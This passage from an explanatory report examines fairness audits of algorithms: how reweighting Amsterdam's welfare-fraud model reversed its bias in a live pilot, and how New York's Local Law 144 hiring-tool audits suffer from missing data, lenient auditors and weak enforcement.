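The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among applicants labelled worthy of investigation, they gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the others, they did the opposite. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the project could continue because the model was fair.

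Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gaps in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, widened. The city had not looked at parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that reweighting by background would not protect people who belonged to several groups, such as migrant women.

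The simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) suggest that such side effects are common. Reweighting may work well when the aim is equal flag rates and the model flags one group too often and another too rarely. Otherwise it can do damage, mostly to small groups in which the outcome is more common. This damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy or the usual parity measures, so the paper advises comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting. Amsterdam compared groups, but on one main measure.

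Lighthouse Reports says other gaps are mathematically guaranteed to widen, which is too strong. The measures cannot all be equal when groups differ in their true rates, but narrowing one gap need not widen another. If a better model made half as many wrong flags in each group and still caught the same people, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to 9, the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 4.7, and the gap in flag rates from 18.5 to 16.5. The trade-off appears when developers shift errors between groups without reducing them, as reweighting mostly does.

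The pilot used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, but the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

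In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council the pilot was over. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own audit had found to be biased. The register now lists the model as out of use, but the entry still includes the city's statement that the model treats groups more equally than present practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

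### Why the bias changed direction

The obvious explanation is that the applicants changed. The developers had trained and corrected the model on records with many more problem cases than ordinary applications contain. But a change in the number of problem cases cannot produce the reversal by itself, as this identity shows:

> false positive share = share of people with nothing wrong × false positive rate

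Suppose the corrected model had equal false positive shares on records like those in the table, so its false positive rates were 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. At those rates, if 93% of ordinary applicants in both groups do not deserve investigation, the false positive share would be 31% higher for non-Dutch applicants. But the pilot found a higher share for Dutch applicants. The false positive rates must therefore have changed, unless a much larger proportion of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants deserved investigation.

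The rates could have changed because somebody had already suspected the applicants in the training data, even those whose applications had nothing wrong. Most applicants in the pilot had aroused no suspicion, and the model may score them differently. Reweighting may also have lowered the scores of ordinary non-Dutch applicants too far. In the bank example, error rates among approved applicants likewise did not hold for everyone who applied.

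Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and the Bayes calculation supports this. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it is less clear whether this would have changed the direction of the bias, because the gap at 0.8 cannot be inferred from totals at 0.56.

The difference could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the rate for women would be 12.2%. That difference of 2.2 points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 points, with a margin of error of 4.1, which only just excludes zero. Lighthouse Reports has published the counts, so anyone can run this test on the real figures.

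The outcomes are also doubtful. The city admitted that "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, and different staff may have applied different standards in the shadow run and in the pilot. In the first example above, the gap would close if investigators changed their minds about only 18 of the 98 wrongly flagged women. Like the caseworkers, the pilot produced more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. If investigators clear these two groups more readily, the groups will show more wrong flags whether a model or a caseworker selects them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the first model showed the opposite pattern.

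More careful labelling would help to separate these explanations. Two investigators could judge the same random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without knowing which had been flagged. The city could also run the original model on the pilot's applications to see whether the reweighting caused the reversal, but it might lack outcomes for people whom only the original model would have flagged, because they may not have been investigated.

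The pilot also had no control arm. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. But the Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, and according to the register, enforcement staff checked every flag. If caseworkers did screen the same applications independently, the city would have had a fair comparison.

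### Does fairness carry over?

Amsterdam's result is less surprising given the controlled studies described earlier, in which a gap that developers had closed on one set of records often reopened on another. Full reversals are rarer. The 2022 skin-condition study by Schrouff and colleagues found a reversal between men and women, but the reversal was too small to mean much.

That study also suggests finding out what changed by testing whether some part of the data still depends on the setting after accounting for the other parts. In Amsterdam, the analyst would first check whether the mix of nationalities had changed, then whether the share of problem cases within each nationality had. The last check would be whether applicants with the same nationality and outcome had different features in the pilot. The analyst needs to know what changed because each remedy suits only one kind of change.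 Reweighting groups, for example, cannot help if a feature has come to mean something different. In the medical data, several things had changed at once, and most correction methods assume that only one has.

Amsterdam's published totals are enough for the first two checks but not for the third, which needs each applicant's features. Without the third check, nobody outside the city can tell whether the model scored a different mix of applicants or the investigators applied different standards.

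### How reporters checked the model without seeing applicants

After a public records request, Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports code, documentation and several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind.

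The totals were confusion tables for eight characteristics, such as gender, Dutch citizenship and being under 30. They covered three sets of records (training and test, shadow run, and pilot) and the model before and after reweighting. These tables contained at most 384 counts, which were enough to confirm the first model's bias and to discover the gap for parents.

Each table covered only one characteristic, so the reporters could not test de Zwart's objection about migrant women. They also had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test records, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The general findings held, but without the original split, nobody can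 rule out that the reweighted model looked fair partly because it was tested on records used to train it.

### What New York's Local Law 144 asks for

New York City's law requires employers and employment agencies to publish a summary of each tool's independent audit and to tell applicants about the tool. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* prohibits using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

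The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the group selected most often. The law calls the result the impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants whose race it knows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
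|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 300 | 87 | 29% | 0.97 |
| Black | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Hispanic | 270 | 63 | 23.3% | 0.78 |
| Native American | 30 | 3 | 10% | 0.33, or left out |

The Hispanic applicants' ratio is below 0.8, which would be a warning sign under the 80% rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish this table and keep using the tool. The city's own rule defines the ratio, so the calculation does not depend on the federal guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind.

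The last row shows an exception. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, according to the notice of adoption from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023). The summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants and the group's selection rate, as Seyfarth explains, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. This result is probably more than noise, though the small numbers are a fair reason for caution. If the tool's true selection rate for Native American applicants were 30%, it would select three or fewer out of 30 only about 1% of the time.

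A percentage is also the wrong kind of limit, because precision depends on the number of people. An auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 in an audit of 100,000 applicants but must include a group of four in an audit of 200. The rule's example tables include groups that small, which JD Supra warns readers to view cautiously.

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

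The law distinguishes historical data, which come from employers' real use of a tool, from test data, which are anything else. Auditors should normally use historical data, but they may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Employers who use the same tool can pool their records under certain conditions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also lets auditors exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the summary discloses it. The paper adds that the rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

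Impact ratios compare only selection rates. The law does not require audits to measure how often a tool rejects people who could have done the job. A tool could select 30 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, for a ratio of 1, while selecting 27 of the 40 qualified people in one group and only 15 of the 40 in the other. These wrongful rejections would be hard to measure, because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, which are common grounds for discrimination in hiring.

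### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for audits in late 2023, taking up to half an hour on each and searching as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came largely from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so employers of hourly workers may behave differently.

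The paper's title refers to how hard these numbers are to interpret. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether its tool meets this test, so two firms can use the same software and only one may have to publish an audit. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not count. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

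Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 80% rule. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. This evidence is consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits but doesn't prove that they did, and tools with ratios above 0.8 may simply be common.

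*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 44 reports, covering 116 audits published up to November 2024, and the results were less favorable. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough for the audit to be included in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

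The data behind the ratios were often poor. About 16% of the reports used test data, some of it of little value. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives every group about the same score. When audits pooled data from several employers, readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that had posted the audit, and different employers' reports sometimes contained many identical results. In 54% of the audits, a ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

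Missing group data were the most serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and several audits lacked this information for more applicants than they included. In the invented example, suppose another 500 applicants did not state their race. If all 500 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would fall from 25% to 11%, and the impact ratio from 0.83 to 0.37. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this extreme case for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

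Even the milder figure assumes that the tool rejected every applicant of unknown group who was assigned to the group. An auditor who knows how many applicants of unknown group the tool selected can calculate a more accurate lower limit. If it selected 140 of the 500, the Black selection rate cannot be below 100 ÷ 760, or 13%. The ratio would then be 0.44 if the highest rate stayed at 30%, as Gerchick and colleagues assume. It would be 0.34 if all 140 were White, because the White rate would rise to 38.6%. Both figures are far below the reported 0.83, so an audit with this much missing data should not announce that a tool has passed. One auditor announced a pass when most applicants' groups were unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a failing result.

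### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

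Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The review therefore found many problems among the employers most willing to comply, and its count does not cover those that published nothing. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DCWP had particular trouble spotting non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

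DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, to consult the city's technology office and to check whether employers repeat their audits every year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody had reported, or to investigate all of the 17. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

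The city's promises are the main change since then. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees but adds no new test for employers to pass.

### Control of the data and the model

The audits in Amsterdam and New York share a weakness, because the audited organisation holds the records and the model. It can choose which period and applicants the data cover, and it knows which version of the model the auditor is testing. Even an honest organisation may supply unrepresentative data because they are the easiest to extract, and the auditor cannot report on data it never received.

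In New York, the employer often does not control the tool either, because it usually rents the software from a vendor. Neither the employer nor its auditor normally has access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the model. The law puts the duty to audit on the employer, partly because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who run an audit firm, list data requirements and data reliability among the law's problems.

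New York requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or in the audit's outcome, which removes the most direct reason to skew the result. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), about a model that selected students for checks on their grants, reports that auditors often have limited access to data and face disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The Amsterdam reporters were independent and had no client, but they still depended on the city to run their tests.

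An independent auditor also needs to know which model produced the results. Gerchick and colleagues could not interpret many changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tool, because the reports gave no version number and the vendor might have replaced the model in between. The hospital's plan therefore names the version and threshold. If its vendor updates the model in March, a February audit applies to software no longer in use. A fixed version also lets a second auditor repeat the calculation, if the first kept the records. Amsterdam had kept several versions of its model, so the reporters could trace the effect of the reweighting, but the city could not reproduce its data split.

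Employers also worry that publishing a gap gives evidence to people who want to sue them. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a promise that results published under a local law will not count against the employer. Fines under Local Law 144 run up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A lawyer might well conclude that publishing a ratio of 0.7 is riskier than publishing nothing.

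The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers that already have an audit consider a "privileged review", in which outside lawyers look for gaps in the audit and the findings can stay confidential. This helps employers fix problems before a regulator finds them, but it also keeps the most informative results from the applicants the law is meant to inform.

Publishing a gap is less risky than it may look to an employer, because a gap does not prove discrimination. Weerts stresses that no measure can replace a court's assessment of the circumstances. Under Dutch law, a rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. Having no audit is also risky in places such as California, where a court may consider the lack of testing. A safe harbour would probably lead more employers to publish their audits, but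 a permanent one would protect an employer that measured a large gap and ignored it. One that lasted only while the employer investigated and corrected the gap would avoid that problem.
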